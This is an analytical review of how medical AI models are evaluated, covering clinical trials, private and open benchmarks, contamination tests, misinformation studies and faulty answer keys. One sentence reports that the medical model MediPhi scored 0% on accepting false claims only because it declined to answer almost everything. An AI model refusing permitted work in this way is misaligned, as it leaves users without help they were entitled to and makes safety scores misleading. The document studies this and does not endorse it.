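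Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied patients' health more rigorously in a randomised trial in the same network, following 9,691 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The notes were again clearly better with the tool.

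An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave GPT-5.4 to 101 American physicians working on NOHARM cases. The physicians' plans improved but often left out good suggestions from the model, and they scored lower than those of many models working alone.

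Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in the Nairobi trial to the tool. But the analysis included 4,693 patients in the group that had the tool, so it could still cause serious harm in as many as 6 patients in 10,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

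## The case for private test data, and the case for open data

Hospitals keep patient records private to protect patients. Researchers sometimes keep test data private to stop developers from training models on them. Either way, other researchers can't repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. How much this matters depends on who holds the data and why.

Private test data come from hospital records, company product logs and the held-out parts of public benchmarks. A hospital that tests a model on its own records learns how well the model handles the hospital's patients, forms and abbreviations. The model is very unlikely to have been trained on those records unless the hospital gave them to the developer.

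Product logs, such as Microsoft's half a million Copilot conversations, record what people ask a company's chatbot. Rivals can't train on these logs, but the company may be able to, depending on its privacy terms. So keeping the logs private does little to rule out contamination when a company tests its own model on them.

If a held-out test set contains nothing confidential, its makers can publish it once they have written a replacement, but a hospital can't do the same with its records because they are confidential.

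### What hospital data add

MedHELM, a suite of medical tests led by Stanford University, has 35 benchmarks, of which 14 are public, 7 gated and 14 private (Bedi and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The team withholds the private benchmarks to comply with privacy rules and to keep the data out of models' training text. The private patient data came through a partnership with Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, though the team doesn't give the origin of each set.

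Some private sets test abilities that are hard to test with published text. In MedConfInfo, the model reads notes about teenagers and picks out sensitive information that the clinic should keep from their parents. In ProxySender, the model works out whether someone other than the patient wrote a message. Few studies test privacy, probably in part because a realistic test requires text that nobody is allowed to publish.

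Other private sets depend on local practice. ClinicReferral contains questions about referrals to one clinic, and HospiceReferral tests whether a model can identify patients who should go to a hospice. A model with excellent medical knowledge may still be wrong about which patients a given clinic accepts. Another hospital would need its own version, which it could build in the same way.

Of the 29 clinicians who checked MedHELM's list of medical tasks, 26 were from Stanford. This local focus limits what other hospitals can learn from the results.

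### Private and public scores in MedHELM

If contamination inflates scores on public tests, models should do worse on private tests of the same difficulty. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), suggests using the private sets to estimate how well public results carry over to unseen data. Its main text doesn't report that comparison, but its category scores give a rough idea of the result. The table combines those scores with the access levels listed in the preprint.

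| Category | Benchmarks | Private ones | Range of nine models' average scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with patients | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 6 | 1 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Help with medical research | 6 | 1 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Decision support | 12 | 3 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration | 5 | 4 | 0.53–0.63 |

Private sets make up most of both the highest-scoring category and the lowest-scoring one, administration. The team suggests that models may do badly at administration because their training data didn't include such work. But the lowest administrative scores come from the category's only set that isn't private, a gated one in which models assign billing codes to MIMIC-IV notes. DeepSeek R1 averages 0.61 on all five administrative sets and 0.69 without the billing-code set, close to its 0.70 in decision support.

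These figures don't rule out contamination in the public scores. The private and public sets contain different tasks with different scoring, so a difference in difficulty could hide the effect of contamination. Measuring that effect requires public and private items of the same kind.

Published counts of MedHELM's public sets disagree, mainly because the suite has grown. An early version had 31 datasets in total. The preprint has 14 public sets out of 35, and the journal version has 16 out of 37 because the team added MedQA and MedMCQA. In their comparison of test suites, Warner and colleagues give both counts and, elsewhere, 13 out of 35. The 13 matches neither version's list and is probably a mistake.

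### Why Medmarks uses only open data

Medmarks, by Warner and colleagues, is a suite of 30 benchmarks that anyone can use without credentials or a signed agreement. The team even excluded tests built on the gated MIMIC records, such as MIMIC-CDM and EHRNoteQA. Their main objection to MedHELM is that outsiders can't repeat the whole test.

Open data also make it easier to test many models. Warner and colleagues tested 61, compared with nine in MedHELM. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open models on 326,000 questions from 93 datasets. Testing on this scale would be much harder if each dataset's owner had to run every model.

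Private tests tend to leave out small models. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) describes the first version of MedHELM, in which the team planned 186 runs and completed 170. The other 16 are missing because the secure system that held the patient data couldn't run two small models on eight private sets. For the journal version, the team tested small models only on public sets. The results on hospital data therefore omit some of the models that a hospital running its own system most needs to compare.

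Sayed and Schuldt (2025) warn in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that closed leaderboards may discourage smaller laboratories, which could struggle to get fair recognition. They describe MedHELM as closed to outside submissions. According to the journal version, researchers can now submit a model, and the MedHELM team runs it on the private sets and then publishes the scores.

The most practical benefit of open data is that outside researchers can find mistakes. Cruz and Rey-Blanco could show that a common testing program cut HealthBench Professional conversations short because OpenAI had published the tasks. MedHELM found a different fault in a gated set of radiology reports: some reference summaries contained facts from the patient's record that the model never received. Other researchers with access to those reports could have found this too, but they can't check the 14 private sets for similar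 faults.

Visitors to MedHELM's website can read individual records only from the public sets, which makes low scores on the private sets hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek R1 scored below 0.6 on two of the four private administrative sets. The model may have done the tasks badly, but unclear instructions or wrong reference answers could produce the same scores.

Even MedHELM relied on open data to check its model graders. It compared the graders' marks with clinicians' marks on two datasets with free-text answers, which it chose partly because they were public and therefore easier to share with clinicians. It did not make this comparison for the private free-text datasets, such as one in which the model writes an empathetic reply to a mental health patient.

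Open data are also easy to train on. Eight of the Medmarks sets come with separate training questions. Warner and colleagues encourage developers to use them, and trained a small model on three of the sets as a demonstration. This is legitimate because the test questions are different, but a higher score afterwards may partly reflect practice with that style of question.

Test sets can also share material. The questions in MedHallu, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, derive from PubMedQA. A developer who trains on PubMedQA may therefore have trained on the source of a MedHallu question without using MedHallu itself.

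### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search a model's training text for the test questions. For most leading models only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. A model that reproduces a long and unusual passage has almost certainly memorised it, but one that doesn't may still have learned the answer.

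Testers can also compare a model's scores on published questions with its scores on equivalent questions it can't have seen, but equivalent questions are hard to produce. The altered MedQA questions differ from the originals in format, and LiveClin's recent cases differ from exam questions in difficulty, so neither set can be used to measure how many points contamination adds to a medical score, and few direct measurements exist.

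### The NOHARM experiment

Wu and colleagues made a better comparison possible on June 16, 2026, when they published 30% of the NOHARM test, with its rubrics, and kept the other 70% private. Both parts contain consultations from the same hospital, prepared and scored in the same way. A model that has seen neither part should do about equally well on both, apart from chance differences in difficulty.

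The team first compared models' scores on the two parts. The correlation was 0.95 between the scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and 0.92 between the rankings.

The team then built two systems to cheat using the published data. For the first, it gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the published cases and the experts' recommendations with every question, and told the model to use the recommendations where they applied. For the second, it trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google, in four passes over 330 published items. Neither system had access to the held-out cases.

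Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the held-out ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern, so wholesale memorisation of the published cases is very unlikely to explain their scores. The experiment also suggests that a developer whose model memorised the published cases would gain little on the held-out ones.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the experiment with the cheating systems. If contamination raised every model's score on the published cases by ten points, the correlation would stay the same. A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ greatly in ability, because weak models do badly on both parts.

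The gap between a model's scores on published and held-out cases is a better sign of contamination, but a small gap can arise by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's scores on individual cases have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 30 published and 70 held-out cases, the standard error of the gap is 20 × √(1/30 + 1/70), or about 4.4 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of 8 points. Comparing the gap with other models' gaps would help, because all the models face the same hard cases.

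The two cheating systems were extreme examples. They show that the method detects a model that has learned the published cases thoroughly, but it might miss a model whose training data included a few of them once among billions of pages.

The timing also made a clean result likely. Wu and colleagues ran their automated tests in May and June 2026, and they tested some of the models before the cases came out. The developers of the other models had at most a couple of weeks to use the cases. For now, the comparison mainly provides a baseline for checking later models.

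Held-out cases can also leak. Many models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the cases there. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind the search-based tools for connections that would not store the cases, but outsiders can't easily verify such a promise.

A developer could also tune a model to the rubrics instead of the cases. NOHARM rewards complete plans, so training a model to list every follow-up visit and warning sign could raise its score equally on the published and held-out cases. Some of that improvement might help patients, but comparing the two scores couldn't show how much. The comparison also couldn't show how a model would do outside Stanford, where all the cases originated.

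### When a developer holds the test data

A developer that holds the test data also chooses the cases, the settings and the rival models, and can withhold bad results. OpenAI's selection of difficult tasks for HealthBench Professional probably put its own models at a disadvantage, so a conflict of interest doesn't always favour the developer. Outsiders could examine that selection because OpenAI published the tasks, but with unpublished product logs they would have to trust the company's description.

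A developer can also inflate a score without training on the test. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model on its private data, and chance variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the model's true level. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

Universities and independent groups have ties to developers too. Microsoft staff helped build MedHELM, and its first version tested a Microsoft model. Some of the people behind Medmarks work for Prime Intellect, whose model came 15th of 71 configurations on the automatically scored tests. Three of NOHARM's authors report consulting for Google or Google DeepMind, and Google models graded the answers.

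There is no clear sign that these ties changed the results. In NOHARM, for example, the Google and Anthropic graders both gave OpenAI's models the highest marks among the general models. Still, anyone who suspects bias can rerun the Medmarks tests, but only the public parts of NOHARM and MedHELM.

### Held-out sets run by a third party

A held-out set works best when the organisation running it doesn't sell a model. That organisation can publish sample cases, rubrics and scoring code, run every model itself, and report all the scores. NOHARM largely follows this plan. MedHELM does something similar with hospital data by running outsiders' models inside its secure environment.

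The published part then helps people judge the hidden part. If the organisation splits the cases at random and reviewers find faults in 3 of the 30 published ones, roughly 7 of the 70 held-out cases probably have faults too. This estimate is imprecise with so few cases, but outsiders can learn even less about an entirely private test. The organisation can also publish old held-out cases as it adds new ones, so that others can eventually check them all.

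The organization that runs a private test should limit how often a developer may submit a model. Otherwise, the developer can try ten versions and advertise the best. The organization also needs funding. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, a full run costs between $805 and $1,850 per model, including the grading. Charging developers would cover this but create a new financial tie. Wu and colleagues call for strong government support for tests based on real-world data, partly because safety evaluation shouldn't depend on tests that developers build for themselves.

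A hospital could use such a ranking to narrow a long list of models to two or three. It would still have to test those on its own records, because cases from Stanford can't show whether a model will misread another hospital's drug charts.

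## Does the verdict on a model change with the data source?

A hospital that uses a public ranking to shortlist models assumes that they would rank in roughly the same order on its own patients. If they would, the public ranking is good enough for choosing between models. But whether the chosen model is safe enough to use depends on how often it makes mistakes, and a test can rank models correctly while getting their error rates badly wrong.

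Suppose three models give wrong advice on 2%, 4% and 6% of exam questions, and on 10%, 20% and 30% of patient records. Either test would identify the best model. But a hospital that chose that model from the exam results alone would expect it to give wrong advice for one patient in 50, when the actual rate would be one in ten.

The ranking of models can also change with the data source. UltraMedical, the version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training, probably does better than the original model on exam questions, but it was far less safe on the MedHarm queries.

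### False claims in notes, posts and invented cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) tested whether models accept false medical statements more readily from some kinds of text than from others. They sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, according to the journal's comment on the study, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

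The false statements came from three sources. Two physicians took real discharge notes from the MIMIC database and added one false recommendation to each, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, published by HealthManagement. Physicians also picked 140 posts containing common health myths from more than 760 on public forums. The third source was 300 short cases that physicians had written, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, which led the study.

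The neutral prompt asked the model to point out any incorrect medical information. With this prompt, models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of tests with discharge notes and 8.9% of tests with Reddit posts, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. HealthManagement describes the rate for the invented cases as low but gives no figure.

Across all sources, models accepted about 32% of the false statements, but this average depends on how many prompts came from each source. If the rates for the invented cases and the posts were similar, about 62% of the neutral prompts must have used discharge notes (0.62 × 46 + 0.38 × 9 ≈ 32). Equal numbers from each source would have given an average of about 21%.

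The error rate differed fivefold between notes and posts, but the reason is less clear. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct.

The comparison can't establish this, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The posts recommended putting garlic in the rectum, for example, or treated certain foods as equal to prescription blood thinners. The false recommendations in the notes included drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. Many websites debunk popular myths like those in the posts, so the models had probably met the corrections in training. Two physicians made up the false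 advice in the notes for the study, so nobody had debunked it, and some of it sounds like instructions that doctors give.

The study would have found the same gap if writing style had no effect and models accepted 46% of the physicians' inventions and 9% of the myths wherever they appeared.

Two results also suggest that style is not the whole explanation. Models rarely accepted the false statements in the invented cases, although physicians wrote those too. When the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the statement, acceptance rose only from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises medical misinformation. Its article says the team tested the same false claims in both styles, but this conflicts with the descriptions by HealthManagement and Mount Sinai. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rewrite each forum myth as a discharge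 recommendation and each invented recommendation as a forum post.

For a hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge notes, 46% is the more relevant figure under either explanation, because errors in real notes are more likely to resemble the ones physicians invented than internet myths. That figure may even be too low, because the models in the study were told to look for errors and a model asked for a summary is not.

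The study provides less evidence on whether the models' ranking changes with the source. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, and the worst model 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically less than 25%. These figures pool the three sources, so models with similar rates might rank differently on notes alone. GPT-4o would probably still do much better than average. If notes made up about 60% of the prompts and all its mistakes were on notes, it would have accepted roughly 18% of the false recommendations in them.

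The medical model MediPhi accepted 0%, but only because it declined to answer almost everything. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without also knowing how often the model answers and how often it rejects true statements.

### The same scenarios with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, avoids the problem of differing claims by keeping the medical scenarios the same and changing who talked to the model.

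Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The participants, 1,298 UK residents, each worked through one or two scenarios as if the illness were their own. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

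| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Up to about 48% | No clear difference from people using the models |

In the paper, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of the chatbot users named one, their odds were 0.345/0.655, or 0.53. The control group's odds would then be 0.93, which means 48% of that group would have named one.

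Accuracy fell at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out details. Users then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots had. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

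Testing the models alone would have given a near-perfect score for naming conditions. Testing them with simulated patients would have given a score closer to the result with real people on that task, but it would not have shown the drop in choosing a course of action, because simulated patients did as well there as the models alone.

Bean and colleagues tested whether models' scores on 236 MedQA questions predicted which scenarios about the same conditions people would find hard, and found almost no relationship. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

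Simulated patients were weak predictors too. If they had predicted people's results perfectly, the slope would have been 1, meaning that people would have done 30 points better wherever simulated patients did. For the course of action with GPT-4o, the slope was 0.33, so people did only about 10 points better. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative. The margins of error are wide, with ten scenarios per model, but none includes 1.

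One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too uniformly. The team ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. Real people facing the same scenario disagreed far more.

GPT-4o did better than Llama 3 when the models worked alone, choosing the right course of action in 64.7% of cases compared with 48.8%. This 16-point lead made no visible difference when people used the models, since neither group of users differed clearly from the control group. A buyer who chose GPT-4o for its higher score would have got no benefit from it, at least on this task.

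The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or follow advice more carefully. Naming possible conditions is also more of an exam task than something patients need to do. Choosing a course of action matters more for safety, and the gap between models and users was much smaller on that task.

### Newer models and their users

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now out of date. No one appears to have repeated the whole trial with current models, but three later studies cover parts of it.

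In the largest study, SymptomAI by Breda and colleagues, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a system based on Google's Gemini models. When the system led the interview, its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported getting from a clinician in 72% to 78% of cases. Independent clinicians who read the same conversations did worse. So a newer model can get enough information from ordinary people to suggest the right condition, if it asks them for that information.

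The SymptomAI result corresponds to the middle step of the 2024 trial, where chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 70% of conversations. Users in that trial then left some of those conditions out of their own conclusions, and the SymptomAI result doesn't measure that loss. Every SymptomAI participant also used a version of the system, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well with a web search.

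Breda and colleagues found one case in which changing the data source made little difference to accuracy. The system was 77.7% accurate for the main group, who were all Fitbit app users, and 72.6% accurate in 1,509 conversations with a general sample of Americans, whose illnesses differed considerably from those of the main group. The figures may be close because both groups were real people describing their own symptoms.

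*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same Google model. One led users step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. Across 866 conversations with 802 American adults, clinicians who didn't know which chatbot they were rating preferred the structured one. Its answers fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, a rate 8.5% higher than the other chatbot's. A score for the underlying model would have been the same for both chatbots. Google staff ran this study and the SymptomAI one, and neither study measured whether patients' health improved.

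The third study suggests that people still fail to use much of what a model offers. When Wu and colleagues gave physicians GPT-5.4, those who used it averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages per case. If they had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and the model's. These physicians were working on written cases with a much stronger model than those of 2024, so better models alone are unlikely to close the gap for the public.

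### From actors to clinic patients

Google has tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on both actors and real patients. The system interviews a patient by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies, trained actors played the patients, as in a medical school exam, and AMIE performed about as well as primary care doctors, and better in some respects.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE at a Boston clinic belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched. The doctor who would see the patient received AMIE's summary and list of possible diagnoses.

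Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of diagnoses had included it for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment (90%), and its first suggestion was right for 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no clear difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

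AMIE matched or outperformed doctors when the patients were actors, but matched or trailed them when the patients were real. Acted scenarios involve no waiting lists or scan costs, which could explain why the doctors' advantage in practicality appeared only in the clinic. But the studies differed in other ways too. The clinic study used a newer version of AMIE, and its doctors could examine patients and order tests, while AMIE had only the chat.

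The doctors had also usually seen AMIE's suggestions first. They reported having missed the chance to read the summary or transcript in only 16 of the 60 surveys they completed. Seeing the suggestions would tend to make their diagnoses more like AMIE's. It may also have raised AMIE's measured accuracy. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it often rested on the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test.

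The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, although they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. With no stops in 100 conversations, the upper bound on the true rate of safety stops is about 3%. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after the first 50 conversations, so the bound for either version alone is about 6%. These bounds apply only to patients like those in the study. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health problems, for whom a mistake could be especially dangerous.

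### The order of five current models

The clinic study compared one system with doctors, so it can't show whether the ranking of models changes with the data source. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a small study of 2026 models.

In a *Nature Medicine* paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In their prompts, they required the model to answer with one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message and discouraged clarifying questions. In response, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote 17 new cases in lay language and gave them to five models, both with similar instructions and as plain messages.

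| Model | Correct with exam instructions | Correct as a plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% (1st) | 71.8% (2nd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% (2nd) | 68.2% (4th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% (3rd) | 66.8% (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% (4th) | 72.4% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% (5th) | 71.2% (3rd) |
| All five | 63.6% | 70.1% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1, so the order under exam instructions did not predict the order without them. However, the scores for plain messages span less than 6 points, and the order in the second column could easily be due to chance. Each score is based on 170 answers, which would give a standard error of about 3.5 points if the answers were independent. They are not independent, because they cover only 17 cases, so the real error is probably larger. The study provides stronger evidence that the models' scores spread over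 16 points under exam instructions and that most of this spread disappeared without them.

The team traced part of the effect to making the models choose one of four letters. They gave each model the same asthma emergency 25 times in that format and 25 times with the model answering in its own words. When choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

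The medical content was the same in both formats, so the source of the text did not cause the difference. This complicates most comparisons between data sources, since exam questions usually come with answer options and patients' messages don't. A model may do badly on one and well on the other just because of the answer options.

Results also varied between sets of exam-style prompts, so a ranking based on one case, or one wording of it, has very little value. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used 16 published versions of Ramaswamy's asthma prompt, GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 on only 7, the reverse of their result on their own asthma case.

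Researchers, not patients, wrote the plain messages, and the models had only one turn to answer. Two of the five models also graded the free-text answers, though the two agreed 94.7% of the time. The team couldn't use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so the study doesn't overturn the 51.6% figure for that product.

### What a correlation of 0.6 permits

Five models are too few to show how closely rankings agree in general. In the first version of NOHARM, the test of advice on specialist consultations, models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with their results on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. MedQA scores correlated only with a separate NOHARM score for restraint. The revised version by Wu and colleagues uses a different main score and doesn't report these correlations,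 so the figures apply to older models and an older way of scoring.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Here that share is 37% to 41%, so about 60% of the differences in safety remain unexplained. The correlation does not measure absolute error rates, because it would be the same if every system made twice as many errors.

Someone choosing between two models would find the correlation less useful than the chance that the model with the higher benchmark score is also the safer one. If benchmark and safety scores both follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. Correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 give chances of 71% and 72%, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect benchmark.

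That is the average over all pairs of models, and the figure for a particular pair depends on how far apart their benchmark scores are. With a correlation of 0.62, a model that leads by two standard deviations on the benchmark is safer about 87% of the time, while one that leads by half a standard deviation is safer only 61% of the time. A benchmark like this can justify dropping a model that is far behind, but it helps little in choosing between two that are close.

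Buyers mostly face the second situation, because they compare a handful of leading models. If scores within a shortlist vary only 40% as much as scores across all models, and the underlying relationship is the same, the correlation within the shortlist drops from 0.62 to about 0.3. In a random pair from the shortlist, the higher-scoring model is then the safer one only 60% of the time.

Chance errors in the scores can make two tests appear to agree less than they do. This probably explains little of the disagreement here, because models' scores on NOHARM's published and held-out cases agreed closely. The other benchmarks more likely measure something different. GPQA Diamond tests scientific reasoning, and a model can excel at that and still fail to recommend a necessary follow-up test.

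## Who supplies the right answer?

Two tests can also disagree about a model because one of them has faulty reference answers. Every test item needs a standard for a good response, and test builders get these standards from very different sources.

| Reference answer | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Exam key | MedQA | The option the question writer thought best |
| Published conclusion | PubMedQA | What the researchers in one study concluded |
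| Forum reply | MedRedQA | One professional's opinion of a post |
| Rubric | HealthBench | What physicians wanted a good response to contain |
| Billing code | MIMIC-IV | The diagnosis on the hospital's bill |
| Treating doctor's action | CliBench | What the doctor did, whether or not it was wise |
| Later expert review | The NHS medication study | A clinician's judgement after reading the record |

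Any of these can supply a wrong reference answer, and a model that repeats the mistake then scores higher than one that gives good advice.

### Wrong answers in exam keys

Google had physicians check all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). At least three American physicians answered each question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. The team repeatedly sampled sets of three votes for each question and counted it as faulty only if all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. These estimates depend heavily on how many physicians have to object, since the team discarded up to 20.9% of the questions when a majority was enough.

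If 37 of the answer keys are wrong, a model that always chose the medically correct option would score 97.1%, and a model that scored 98% must have matched at least 11 of the wrong keys.

Wrong keys distort the gap between two models even more, because when a key is corrected, the model that matched it loses a point and the model that didn't may gain one. In the worst case, correcting 37 keys would turn a lead of 5.8 percentage points into a tie, but this is unlikely because good models mostly give the same answers. If two equally good models each had an even chance of matching each wrong key, the resulting gap would rarely exceed 0.7 points. But a model that has memorised the test matches all the wrong keys, which could put it 2.9 points ahead of a model that is equally good at medicine.

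Scores are now high enough for flawed test questions to matter. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, and the best two tied at 94.7% on MedQA. Each missed 5.3% of the questions, less than the 6.7% that Google's physicians found to have a wrong answer key or missing information.

The same study suggests that checking the questions every model misses is an easy way to find wrong answer keys. Its 12 main models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions from four medical question sets. A model that audited these questions flagged the key as doubtful for 65 of them (61%), but for only 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. A person still has to check the flagged keys, because the auditing model may make the same mistakes as the others.

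Some faults are obvious on review. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one that asked which nerve is associated with chewing and had the wrong nerve marked as correct. The physician who reviewed exam questions for Warner and colleagues found one about the right blade angle for cleaning below the gums whose only answer options were the letters A, B, C and D.

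An answer key that is right for a multiple-choice question can also be wrong for the same question without options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of this drop probably comes from models' reliance on the options. But an exam key identifies the best of four treatments, and without the list, a model may name a fifth that is just as good. The grader compared each response with the key, so it could have marked that answer wrong.

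Testers often keep the faulty questions so that they can compare new scores with old ones. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026) still used all 1,273 MedQA questions and the original keys for its main results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, and found wrongly extracted facts, faulty formulas and questions with no possible answer. It suggests keeping the unanswerable questions but changing their key to "not available", which would reward a model for identifying them.

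Labels on scientific claims have similar faults. For *Med-V1* (2026), two annotators examined 200 cases in which small models had disagreed with the official label on whether an article supported a claim. They judged that the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was poor in 68% of cases for one model and 71% for the other. These percentages apply only to the sample, because the team drew equal numbers of disagreements from each dataset. The annotators could also see the models' reasoning, and fluent arguments may have persuaded them to accept doubtful answers.

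### Coded records and a single reviewer

Patient records show what doctors decided, but they may not resolve such disputes. When Normand and colleagues tried to use codes from past NHS medication reviews as the right answers, they found that drugs had changed about as often after reviews that found a problem as after those that found none. Looking at periods longer or shorter than three months gave no clearer result.

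Prescriptions change for many reasons, such as a new illness or a patient's preference, and a doctor may deal with a problem without changing one. Scoring a model against these codes would therefore have produced a precise but almost meaningless number.

Fixed safety rules did better, but they also needed a clinician's judgement. The team wrote programs to find ten known kinds of risky prescribing and later dropped two because of programming errors. The other eight flagged 73 patients, and the clinician disagreed with 22 of the flags (30.1%). The clinician accepted all nine flags for an anti-inflammatory painkiller in someone with a stomach ulcer, but only five of ten for methotrexate without a recent liver test. In 20 of the 22 disputed cases, the patient had another problem. The rules can therefore find patients who need a review, but a patient they don't flag may still be at risk.

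Normand and colleagues relied instead on one clinician, who saw the model's output while judging each patient. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. To estimate the size of this effect, the team ran the model ten times on each patient. The model repeated its original decision 96.4% of the time for patients it had flagged at first, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had not.

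A clinician who ignored the model's output should agree with a later run about as often as with the first. The team expected later runs to agree with the clinician on 96.4% of the 206 patients in whom the clinician had found a problem and 62.9% of the 71 in whom the clinician had found none, or about 243 of 277 patients (87.8%). The clinician agreed with the run they saw 95.7% of the time. The team treats the 7.9-point gap as the minimum effect of anchoring.

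The gap is good evidence of anchoring, but 7.9 points is not a strict minimum. The calculation treats all 71 patients without a problem as unflagged in the first run, although the model had flagged 12 of them. The gap could be about 5 to 11 points, depending on which flags disappeared in later runs.

Anchoring casts most doubt on the model's perfect record of finding patients with a problem. The clinician found no problem in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged. On another run, the model would have flagged about 22 of those 59, and the clinician might then have agreed with many of those flags.

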